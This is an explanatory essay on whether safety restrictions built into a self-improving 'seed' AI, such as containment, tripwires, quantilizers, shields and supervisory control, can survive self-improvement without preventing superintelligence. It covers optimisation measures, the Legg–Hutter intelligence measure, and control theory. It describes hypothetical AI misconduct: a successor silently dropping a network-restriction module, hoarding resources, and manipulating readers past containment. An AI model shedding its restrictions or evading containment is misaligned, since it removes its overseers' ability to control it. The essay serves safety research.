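# Can a safety restriction be built into an AI without stopping it from becoming superintelligent?

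## What would it mean to build a small safety restriction into an AI?

A safety seed is a small restriction that designers build into an artificial intelligence (AI) at the start and intend to remain in force as the system improves itself. The usual example is containment, which limits the channels through which a system can affect or learn about the outside world. The idea is part of a long discussion about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Designers may be able to impose a restriction only while the system is weak, so they would like to know that it will still work as the system becomes more capable and that it will not permanently prevent the system from becoming strong.

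The term "safety seed" appears to have no established use in writing on AI safety, but earlier work has considered the question. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) maps how a superintelligence might come to cause a disaster, and one branch of the map covers safety measures "built into the seed AI before its launch".

### Seed AI and superintelligence

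The argument that machines might improve themselves without limit goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still.

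Unlike Good's machine, a seed AI need not start out cleverer than everybody. In *Re: seed AI*, a message to a mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined the term and stood by its definition as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. According to *Seed AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, the program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and improve over many iterations until it surpassed the human level. This loop, in which each version designs a more capable successor, is called recursive self-improvement. Barrett and Baum include improvements to hardware as well as software. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is below human level in most respects but has a talent for coding and AI research, which might be enough to start the loop.

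Researchers disagree about whether the loop would run all the way to superintelligence. Barrett and Baum cite sceptics who think it far from certain that people could build even a human-level AI, or that such an AI could build better ones. Yampolskiy (2015) analysed the limits that computation places on the process. In 2026 AI companies give their own models a growing share of their coding and research, but people still do part of the work, and a seed AI that needs no human help remains hypothetical.

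The definition of superintelligence given above comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses a similar one, "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The qualifiers "virtually" and "nearly" matter when an AI is restricted. Barrett and Baum require an AI to be significantly more intelligent than humans in *all* respects, so a restriction that left a system poor at one skill, such as forging signatures, would by itself disqualify the system under their definition but not under Bostrom's. Some tasks also have a ceiling. No machine can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, for example, so Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* requires only that the system be strongly superhuman in each domain or else optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

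It also helps to have some picture of what a restriction acts on. A common one treats intelligence as optimisation: a search through the available options for one that ranks high on some scale of preference. Yudkowsky suggested a way to measure this in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target that the system hit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* turns the fraction into bits with a logarithm:

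bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

A system that reaches the second-best of eight possible outcomes has exerted −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits of optimization. Reaching the best of the eight takes 3 bits, and 20 bits correspond to reaching an outcome in about the top one in a million. A safety restriction rules out some options. If it rules out the best of the eight, the system can achieve at most 2 bits instead of 3. This is one reason people suspect that every restriction reduces capability somewhat.

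### What a restriction can limit

Some restrictions remove an AI's channels to the world, and others remove actions it can take. Barrett and Baum's example of the first kind is a metal box around the computer that blocks its radio emissions. The box does not limit what the AI can compute, but it closes one route by which the AI might signal to the outside. Their example of the second kind is code that prevents the AI from physically moving objects. A robot arm may still be plugged in, but the software does not pass on the command to move it.

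A designer could also restrict the AI's goal. Barrett and Baum report an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost any simple goal could be unsafe, even playing chess well, because a system relentlessly trying to improve its chess could use all the world's resources. A designer might therefore replace "play chess as well as possible" with "win this game on this computer". The narrower goal removes one obvious reason to hoard hardware, but that may not be enough to prevent hoarding.

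Other restrictions limit the changes a system may make to itself. Barrett and Baum call these takeoff limits, where "takeoff" is the period when successive versions grow more intelligent. One example is a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each change the system proposes to its own code. A crude gate might install a new version only if it passes a fixed list of tests.

Finally, designers can limit an AI's computing resources. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its makers have deliberately limited it to match a human's ability. The *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) describes the same idea as limiting memory, processing and speed to fit human capabilities. One example is a cap on working memory. Such a cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, so if it works as intended, the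 system never becomes superintelligent. We therefore shouldn't expect every safety restriction to allow superintelligence, and whether any worthwhile restriction can allow it remains an open question.

Bostrom sorts these methods into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it is trying to do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) sets out his list. The capability control methods are boxing (physical or informational containment), incentives (a reward mechanism that humans control), stunting (inferior hardware or data) and tripwires (automatic shutdown if the AI becomes too dangerous). The motivation selection methods are direct specification (programming in principles such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics), domesticity (teaching the AI to stay within certain constraints), indirect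 normativity (giving the AI a procedure for selecting better moral rules) and augmentation (starting from a mind that is already benign, such as a human one).

The split between capability control and motivation selection mostly fits the five kinds of restriction. Limits on channels, actions and computing resources are capability control, and limits on goals are motivation selection. Limits on self-changes can be either. A lock that stops a system from making itself smarter controls its capability, and one that stops it from editing its goals protects its motivation, but both locks might use the same few lines of code applied to different files. Incentives fit none of the five kinds, because a reward removes no options and only changes which one brings the most reward.

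Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for artificial general intelligence (AI at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains). It separates external constraints on behaviour from safe internal design, and puts the "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, under internal design. Barrett and Baum treat the same oracle as a form of confinement, alongside the sealed computer. Neither classification is wrong, because an oracle's outputs are limited and somebody has to write that limit into the software. So a claim such as "confinement is hopeless" can be about quite different machines depending on who wrote it.

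*Option control* points out that an agent's options depend on both its environment and its capabilities, so designers can reduce those options by changing either. A locked door, for example, changes a prisoner's environment without reducing the prisoner's intelligence. *Option control* adds that if an AI has no option with a non-trivial probability of leading to a takeover, its motivation stops mattering for that danger, although it still matters for others. Containment is attractive as a safety seed because it could provide safety without requiring the AI to be unintelligent or well-meaning.

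Choosing how strict to make the restriction is difficult. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on capability control, notes that an AI must interact with the world to be useful and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. Stunting has a similar difficulty, since the designer must keep the AI too limited to improve itself out of control but capable enough to do something worthwhile.

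### Restrictive relative to what?

The word "small" in the description of a safety seed refers to the size of what the designers install, not to how much it forbids. A short rule such as "produce no output" can forbid nearly everything. A safety measure is "minimally restrictive" if it forbids only what the stated safety condition requires it to forbid.

Let *S* be the set of the unrestricted system's possible behaviours that the safety condition permits, and let *R* be the set that remains once the restriction is in place. The restriction achieves safety if *R* lies inside *S*, and it is minimally restrictive if *R* is exactly *S*. Both properties therefore depend on the safety condition, which somebody has to write down.

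Suppose a laboratory holds every message from its AI until an operator has read it. If the safety condition is "no unread message leaves the building", this rule is minimally restrictive, because it stops exactly the messages that the condition prohibits. If the condition is instead "no message from the system leads to anyone's death", the same rule forbids too much, because it holds back harmless messages that the operator has not read yet. It also forbids too little, because the operator may read a recipe for a poison, fail to understand it and send it on. Whether a rule is minimal or excessive therefore depends on the safety condition.

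Published definitions differ in this way. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. This is close to asking for a minimally restrictive measure, with harm to humans as the condition. Barrett and Baum define containment as no AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead great enough to permit complete world domination. They define goal safety as an AI not using such an advantage to cause a global catastrophe. An AI that took over the world and then ran it kindly would fail the test for containment but pass the one for goal safety. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe, and they concede that this is contestable. Choosing the condition is partly a moral decision,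 which engineers cannot settle by improving the restriction.

### Existence, recognition and survival

Once the condition is fixed, whether a safety seed can work divides into three separate questions. Does a design exist that is both safe and able to become superintelligent? Can anyone recognise such a design in advance? Does its restriction stay in place as the system improves itself? It is easy to mistake an argument about one of these questions for an answer to another.

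*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that nobody can show that a non-deterministic system (one whose behaviour its inputs do not fully fix) is always safe, or that a deterministic system is superintelligent in practice. It concludes that the field of AI safety is unlikely to succeed in creating a controlled superintelligence. That conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because people might build such a system without being able to show that they had. The conclusion may still be true, since designers who cannot tell good designs from bad would need a great deal of luck, but this claim about the odds needs separate support.

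An AI can be safe even if nobody can prove that it is. Suppose engineers take a seed AI that everyone agrees is safe and capable, and add a routine that checks the even numbers from four upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. If the routine finds one, it releases a toxin. Goldbach's conjecture in number theory is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the routine will search forever without releasing the toxin, and the altered design is exactly as safe as the original. But until somebody proves the conjecture, no inspector could certify the altered design as safe. Alfonseca and colleagues argue more generally that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm humans or whether it displays superintelligence. Even if their whole argument is correct, it does not show that no program can be both safe and superintelligent.

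A restriction that inspectors can recognize may still not survive when the system rewrites itself. Inspectors might read all of a seed AI's code and correctly confirm that it never opens a network connection. The system could later write a faster successor and drop the module that contained the rule, because the module slowed it down. Barrett and Baum note that safe goals, too, may be useless if they are not stable. According to an old optimistic argument, preserved in the edit history of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on seed AI, a system with a friendly goal will decline any modification that would change the goal, if it can predict well enough, and will therefore remain safe indefinitely. Even if that argument works for goals, it doesn't show that the system has a reason to copy a rule about network connections, which is not a goal, into its successor.

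A restriction can also last without being useful to someone who wants a superintelligence. Suppose a read-only chip holds every line of a seed AI's code, and the system has nowhere else to run a program. Inspectors can verify the lock by examining the chip, and the software can't rewrite it, however clever it is. But the lock lasts because it prevents all self-improvement, so the seed AI never becomes a superintelligence.

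## Does every restriction cost some capability?

Few restrictions are as drastic as a chip that blocks all self-improvement, but a short argument suggests that even mild ones must cost something. A system with more options can do whatever a system with fewer options can do, so the best option in a smaller set cannot beat the best in a larger set that contains it. Let *A* be the full set of options, let *R* be the part that a restriction leaves, and let *f* measure how well an option serves the system's goal. Then

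best *f* in *R* ≤ best *f* in *A*

The two sides are equal whenever *R* still contains one of the best options. If the police close the road through Oxford, a driver going from London to Brighton loses nothing.

A restricted system will nearly always do worse at some task, but this matters little. Whether it does worse on average depends on how much weight each task gets. Doing worse at some task or on average does not imply that the system can never become superintelligent, although the argument can seem to show this.

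### The best of 1,000 plans

How much capability a restriction removes can vary, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 plans, with independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of *n* such plans has an expected score of *n*/(*n* + 1), so the best of 1,000 scores 0.99900 on average. If a restriction removes ten plans (1%) at random, the best of the remaining 990 scores 0.99899 on average. The best original plan is still available 99% of the time, and in those cases the AI loses no capability.

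If the restriction instead removes the ten highest-scoring plans, the AI must use the eleventh-best plan, which has an expected score of 990/1,001, or 0.98901. This lowers the expected score by nearly a thousand times as much as removing ten plans at random.

Even that loss is only about 1%, because the scores are evenly spread. If the best plan instead scored 1, the next best 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, removing the top ten would cut the best available result from 1 to 1/11, or about 0.09. Removing ten at random would still leave a best result of 0.995 on average.

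The subset argument also assumes that the system finds its best option. Suppose the AI has time to score only 100 of the 1,000 evenly spread plans, chosen at random. The best one it finds scores 0.990 on average. If a restriction first removes the worse half of the plans, that average rises to 0.995. So when a system cannot search every option, a restriction that rules out poor ones can improve its results. Safety restrictions may not do this, because they rule out dangerous plans, which are not necessarily poor.

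### Some task always rewards the forbidden behaviour

For almost any forbidden behaviour, one can invent a task that rewards nothing else. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a general method for doing this. An agent's policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of observations and rewards. If two policies act differently after some history, an environment can replay that history, then give full reward forever to an agent that takes one policy's action and no reward to an agent that takes the other's. The environment needs to store only a short history and a single action, so it is simple to program even if the policies are complex.

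This method works for any policy, including a restricted one. If one environment rewards only an AI that sends unread messages, another rewards only an AI that holds them back. Leike and Hutter conclude that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

This is consistent with the subset argument because the two make different comparisons. The subset argument uses the best policy for each environment separately. A real system does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to use one policy in all of them.

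*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player would keep answering "Yes", but the questioner intends to shoot a player who says it in the thirteenth round. Suppose a restriction allows the player only twelve yeses. It saves the player's life in this game, but costs the player $80 out of a possible $200 in a version without the gun. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the more intelligent answer in the thirteenth round, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. Whether a restriction helps or hurts in a single environment therefore tells us little about how much it reduces intelligence.

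### Average performance depends on the weights

Averaging over environments requires a weight for each one. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so the weight is 1/1,024 at 10 bits and about a billionth at 30 bits.

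Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they consider a preference for simple explanations to be part of intelligence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on their measure, although it excels at chess, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

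On this measure, the capability lost to a restriction is AIXI's score minus the best score that any permitted agent can reach. The loss is exactly zero if the restriction leaves AIXI's behaviour unchanged or permits another agent with an equal score. For example, closing one of two identical output ports would cause no loss.

Banning an action outright will usually reduce an agent's capability. In an environment where each observation names the action that will earn a reward, AIXI would normally come to take the named action every time, while an agent under the ban would miss the reward whenever that action was forbidden. But the total loss cannot exceed the combined weight of the environments in which AIXI might take a forbidden action, which could be large or negligible depending on the ban.

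Some very broad restrictions barely reduce capability. Leike and Hutter consider the requirement that a computer be able to run the agent's policy. This excludes AIXI, but they prove that policies meeting the requirement can score arbitrarily close to it. A program can store AIXI's moves for the first *k* steps in a table and then do anything, because their version of the measure discounts later rewards. If each step's reward counts 5% less than the last, everything after step 100 makes up about 0.6% of the total, so an agent that copied AIXI for 100 steps and then shut down would lose at most 0.006. The proof shows that such a table exists, but not how to fill it in.

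That example also shows why a small loss on the measure can be a large one in practice. Few buyers would want a machine that stops after 100 steps. A single hospital, with its own staff, patients and computers, also takes a very long program to describe, so it has almost no weight in the measure. A restriction could make an AI useless in that hospital while barely changing its score.

#### Which weights?

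The weights depend on the programming language used to measure K. (Strictly, they depend on a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.) Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages, but a difference of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

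In one example, Leike and Hutter use this freedom to give a single environment 0.999 of the weight. In that environment, the agent gets full reward forever if its first action is α and none if it is β. An agent that begins with α therefore scores above 0.999, and one that begins with β scores below 0.001. A restriction that forbids β as the first action would not lower the highest achievable score, whereas one that forbids α would lower it by more than 0.998.

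They also prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", some weighting of environments brings that policy's score as close as desired to the top score. The construction gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AI that starts with this belief has no reason to test it, so it never finds out that the belief is false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites this construction, the "dogmatic prior", as a notable case in which AIXI itself fails to learn to act optimally.

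Nobody would choose such a language in practice, and Leike and Hutter call these choices unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural choice. A definition could require short translators to and from some reference language, though someone would still have to choose that language.

A designer may do better to weight environments according to the work the system is meant to do. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the Legg–Hutter measure as one of a family of measures that can give each environment any nonnegative weight. Suppose a hospital gives 98% of the weight to diagnosis and 2% to ordering supplies online. If cutting off the internet prevents ordering but doesn't affect diagnosis, the weighted average falls by at most 0.02. A wholesaler with the opposite weights could lose as much as 0.98 from the same restriction.

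Tasks can be given equal weight if there are finitely many of them. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) discusses the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all optimisers perform identically for certain distributions of tasks. If every way of assigning scores to plans is equally likely, it makes no difference on average which plans a system tries. The strange result is that banning some plans does not lower the system's average performance, as long as it has enough others to try.

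Intelligence also brings no benefit if all tasks are weighted equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that this assumption makes past data useless as evidence. After 1,000 years of blue skies, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Anyone who thinks intelligence is useful must therefore give some tasks more weight than others, and a restriction can then reduce capability.

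### Falling short of superintelligence

A superintelligence only has to be far better than humans, not as capable as possible. A restriction therefore prevents superintelligence only if it reduces the system's capability so much that the system is no longer far better than humans.

Suppose that in the example with evenly spread scores, the best human planners reach 0.90. The AI beats them with or without the ten best plans, scoring 0.999 with the full list and 0.989 without those ten. With the steeper payoffs, if humans usually find the fifth-best plan, they score 1/5, or 0.20. An unrestricted AI scores five times as much, but an AI without the top ten plans scores 0.09, less than half the human result. The same restriction can therefore make little difference or prevent superintelligence, depending on how much of the value lies in the few best plans.

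*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes universal intelligence as a continuous score that improves, in principle, with more computing power and data. The score has no obvious point at which superintelligence begins, so any cut-off is a matter of judgement. Because more computing power raises the score, designers may sometimes be able to make up for a restriction with better hardware. For example, a faster computer may restore the performance lost to a safety check that slows the system's search, but it can't recover the best plans if the restriction rules them out.

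Experiments are needed to measure how much real safety measures reduce capability, a loss known as the alignment tax. The subset argument gives the direction of this loss but not its size.

### Are the dangerous plans also the best ones?

How much capability an AI loses to a safety restriction depends heavily on whether the restriction removes plans roughly at random or removes mostly the highest-scoring ones. There is good reason to fear the second, because extra resources help with almost any goal, as in Omohundro's chess example, so plans to seize them will tend to score well.

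But the score may not include everything that matters. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. A plan that makes a fortune and crashes the market would rank near the top if the score counted only the winnings, but near the bottom if it counted everything the operators cared about. Forbidding the plan makes the AI worse at making money, but takes away nothing the operators wanted on balance. Some of the apparent loss of capability from safety restrictions comes from measuring capability against an incomplete goal.

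A restriction can even raise performance when the reward an agent observes differs from the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives the example of a robot that receives falsely high rewards in the shower. A robot that seeks the highest observed reward will tend to end up there. The paper's alternative is an agent that first explores every state, then picks one at random from those above some reward threshold and stays there. If 100 states pass the threshold and only the shower is corrupt, this agent ends up in the shower 1% of the time. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall in true reward gets close to zero when corrupt states are a small enough fraction of the total.

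#### Quantilizers

The robot's rule is a version of the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016). A safety filter replaces an action only when that action would make a later failure unavoidable, so it needs some way to recognise such actions. A quantilizer instead restricts how hard the system optimises, so it does not need to recognise dangerous actions.

The designer starts with a distribution of actions that seems reasonably safe, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and chooses an action at random from that part. With *q* = 0.01, it samples from the best 1% of what the human might do.

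Taylor proves that the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the original distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, chooses only from a hundredth of the original distribution, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. If a human would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000. If a human would cause one in every hundred decisions, the guarantee is worthless, because 100 times 1% is 100%.

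In the example with 1,000 evenly spread plans, suppose the trusted distribution makes every plan equally likely. The quantilizer chooses among the top ten, whose average score is 0.99451. That is only 0.0045 below the best plan's score, so the restriction sacrifices little performance. But suppose the highest-scoring plan is catastrophic. A maximiser would choose it every time, a random choice would select it one time in 1,000, and the quantilizer would choose it one time in ten. This is exactly 100 times the risk of a random choice, the most that Taylor's guarantee allows, so the quantilizer satisfies the guarantee but is still far too dangerous to use.

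According to MIRI, quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep expected harm low in this sense. Designers who want the same guarantee can therefore get more expected utility only by changing *q* or the trusted distribution, and both choices are awkward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from. It also warns that adjusting *q* may seem to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

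By the first section's measure of optimisation, choosing from the top 1% of possible actions, weighted by the trusted distribution, takes at least −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. Each further bit halves *q* and doubles the bound on harm. Guaranteeing a plan that a human would produce only once in a billion tries takes about 30 bits, which raises the bound on harm a billionfold. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and a human base distribution is roughly as good as the best of 100 human attempts, which, for a single decision, is useful but probably not superintelligent.

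A system that did this well at every decision might outperform any human over a long project, but the guarantee would weaken as the project went on. If the system quantilizes each step separately, a particular sequence of three actions can become 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely as it was under the original distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This restriction therefore trades capability against safety, and designers who set it strictly enough for a strong guarantee may have to give up superintelligence.

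### Does superintelligence have to be unpredictable?

In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Cortese (2014) argues that "to remove unpredictability from superintelligence is to remove superintelligence itself". People want a seed AI so that it will think of things they cannot, and Cortese thinks it makes no sense to also want an accurate forecast of what it will come up with. If safety requires such a forecast, every effective safety restriction would prevent superintelligence.

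*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. If someone could, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof treats the ability to predict decisions as a form of intelligence, which is not always right. A clerk with no special talent could work out a deterministic program's next decision by following its source code, given its inputs and unlimited time and paper. The conclusion is more plausible for the people who would have to supervise the system, since they would have to predict its decisions in real time by their own reasoning.

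Safety doesn't require predicting every decision. Yampolskiy points out that the makers of Deep Blue did not know which moves it would play, but they could predict that it would try to win. He also quotes a discussion from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, according to which we become less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome as the program becomes more intelligent. For example, it is easier to predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner than to predict its tenth move.

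A restriction can let people predict some of a program's behaviour without understanding its strategy. In chess, for example, a bishop never leaves the colour of square on which it starts, and this holds for any program that obeys the rules, however strong it becomes. The rule removes a huge number of moves but leaves plenty of room for superhuman play. Cortese's conclusion would follow only if a safety condition required designers to predict the things that make a superintelligence useful, such as the content of its discoveries. A condition such as "no signal leaves through this port" does not require that.

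The prediction is easy in chess because the rules describe everything that can happen on the board. Other domains are less well understood. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital on an agent that knows facts we do not and can win with options that we would not recognise even if we saw them. Arbital gives human psychology as an example of a domain where this is likely, because it is complicated and people keep finding surprising ways to influence each other. A prediction that no message will manipulate its reader is much less safe than a prediction that no radio signal will leave a sealed room.

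Yampolskiy concludes that safer AI is possible, but that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. His proof does not establish that impossibility, because a system can be unpredictable in most respects and still reliably avoid one particular harm. Cortese's own proposal also relies on prediction. He wants a seed AI to raise human intelligence to match its own before each round of self-improvement, so that no agent becomes superintelligent relative to the others. Designers would have to predict at least that the AI would keep doing this.

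### A threshold for unlimited self-improvement

A restriction that only slightly reduces a seed AI's initial capability might still matter a great deal, because a seed AI has to turn its initial abilities into greater ones. Hall (2007) asks in *Self-improving AI* whether there is a level of capability, which he calls universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. A system below that level might improve for a while and then get stuck.

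Hall describes several reasons to doubt that universality exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Early learning programs such as AM and Eurisko started well but then stalled. A theoretical objection is that every learning system needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some conclusions over others that fit the same data. A strong bias makes learning faster but narrower, so on this view any usable learner must have limited generality.

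Hall nevertheless thinks that universality is possible, and finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their ways and die, but there seems to be no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could in principle imitate such a community. Hall suggests that the average person may fall just below universality and a research scientist above it. His evidence for placing the line there is thin, consisting mostly of an estimate that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and he admits that IQ tests do not measure innovative ability.

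Hall's distinction between speed and level of learning is useful for judging safety restrictions, although he does not discuss them. He expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a human on hardware of the same cost, and could read an average book in one second. If a safety check slowed this system a hundredfold, it would still work ten times as fast as a human and read the book in 100 seconds. If the system was above the threshold before, the delay alone would not put it below.

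A restriction on what the system can learn is more worrying, because it acts as an extra inductive bias. Hall answers the objection about bias by saying that individuals often have the wrong bias, but a community can search through many until it finds one that fits. A safety seed is a bias that designers do not want the system to revise. A seed that concerns only which cables carry signals need not interfere with that search, but one that forbids the system to consider certain hypotheses or designs may block those needed for the next improvement.

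A restriction that only slightly delays a system well above Hall's threshold may also end progress for one that has just reached it. As a rough model, suppose that each version of an AI would design a successor 10% more capable than itself, and that a restriction takes away 1% of each successor's capability. Capability then grows by 8.9% per version and doubles in about eight versions instead of seven. If each successor would have been only 0.5% more capable, the same restriction makes capability fall by about 0.5% per version. A one-off loss would do less damage in this model because it would lower the starting point without changing the growth rate. Real improvement probably won't proceed at a constant rate, and nobody has measured where Hall's threshold lies, if it exists.

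## Can a restriction forbid only what is unsafe?

A restriction that removed only unsafe behaviour would still let a system do everything the safety condition allows. Control engineers worked out in the 1980s how to compute such a restriction for machines simple enough to describe completely. Researchers later adapted the idea to systems that learn, and a theorem from 2025 gives conditions under which a learner under such a restriction can become as good as the best safe system.

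### The least restrictive supervisor

Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describes a machine by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor watches these events and can disable some, such as the start of a new job, but not others, such as a breakdown. The designer lists the acceptable sequences, and the supervisor has to keep the machine within them.

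Since the supervisor cannot forbid a breakdown, it has to steer clear of any situation in which a breakdown would be unacceptable. Ramadge and Wonham express this as a condition on the set *K* of sequences that the supervisor permits, which includes the beginnings of those sequences:

*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

Here Σᵤ is the set of events that the supervisor cannot disable, and *L* contains everything the machine can physically do. The set *K* of permitted sequences is called controllable if, whenever an event in Σᵤ can physically follow a permitted sequence, the longer sequence is also in *K*.

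If two sets are controllable, so is their union, because any sequence in the union belongs to one of the two sets, and no uncontrollable event can take it outside that set. A designer can therefore combine all the controllable sets that satisfy the specification into the largest one, which Ramadge and Wonham call "minimally restrictive". If this set is empty, no supervisor can enforce the specification. Otherwise, an algorithm can find it in at most *mn* rounds, where *m* is the number of states in a model of the machine and *n* is the number in a model of the specification.

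In their example, a cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms. Each one-way door admits only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can close every door except one. The animals must never share a room and must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave its starting room first, then shuts the other in. If the cat leaves, it can roam the rest of the maze, but the mouse can use only the three rooms from which it can get home. Any supervisor that allowed more would break one of the two rules.

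The maze has only 25 combinations of cat and mouse positions, but the number of combinations grows quickly as a system gains parts. Ten machines with five states each have about 10 million joint states (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*).

A more basic difficulty is that the supervisor may not see every event. For example, a system may be safe as long as two valves are never open together. A supervisor with sensors can leave both unlocked and lock one as soon as the other opens. Without sensors, it has to keep one locked permanently, and locking either one is equally safe. Wonham and colleagues explain that under partial observation there need not be a unique least restrictive supervisor. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that the control problem also becomes computationally intractable in general.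 People supervising an AI would often have incomplete information too. For example, they cannot see what a reader will do with two messages that are dangerous only in combination.

### Shields for systems that learn

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a "shield" to such a system, which forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. The shield can either give the system a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the system has chosen it.

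To compute a shield, the designer treats safety as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. A state is winning if the system can stay safe from there forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. While its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out whether or not it is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the learner from opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100 litres before the valve could close again. The learner's task is to save energy on heating, but the shield needs no information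 about the heater.

This shield is minimally restrictive only relative to the designer's model of the tank. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but the shield would prevent it. If a fault let in 3 litres per second, the shield would let the learner open the valve at 93 litres and overflow the tank. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) stresses that if a model leaves out something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it. The paper reports that current methods can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far larger ones.

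Könighofer and colleagues also consider absolute guarantees unrealistic in some settings, such as a drone that shares the sky with erratic aircraft. Designers can accept a small risk instead, but they then have to decide how to count it. Suppose a system takes four steps, choosing at each between A, which is harmless, and B, which has a 10% chance of disaster. If the total risk must not exceed 10%, the system can choose B at most once. A shield that checked each step separately would permit B every time, because choosing B once and A from then on carries only a 10% risk. Choosing B four times would raise the total risk to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield that tracked earlier choices could enforce the limit, but after permitting B once, it would have to forbid B at later steps.

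### A theorem about perfect filters

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce the performance that a safe learner eventually reaches, despite the common worry that overriding a learner's actions will hold back its learning and limit how good it can become.

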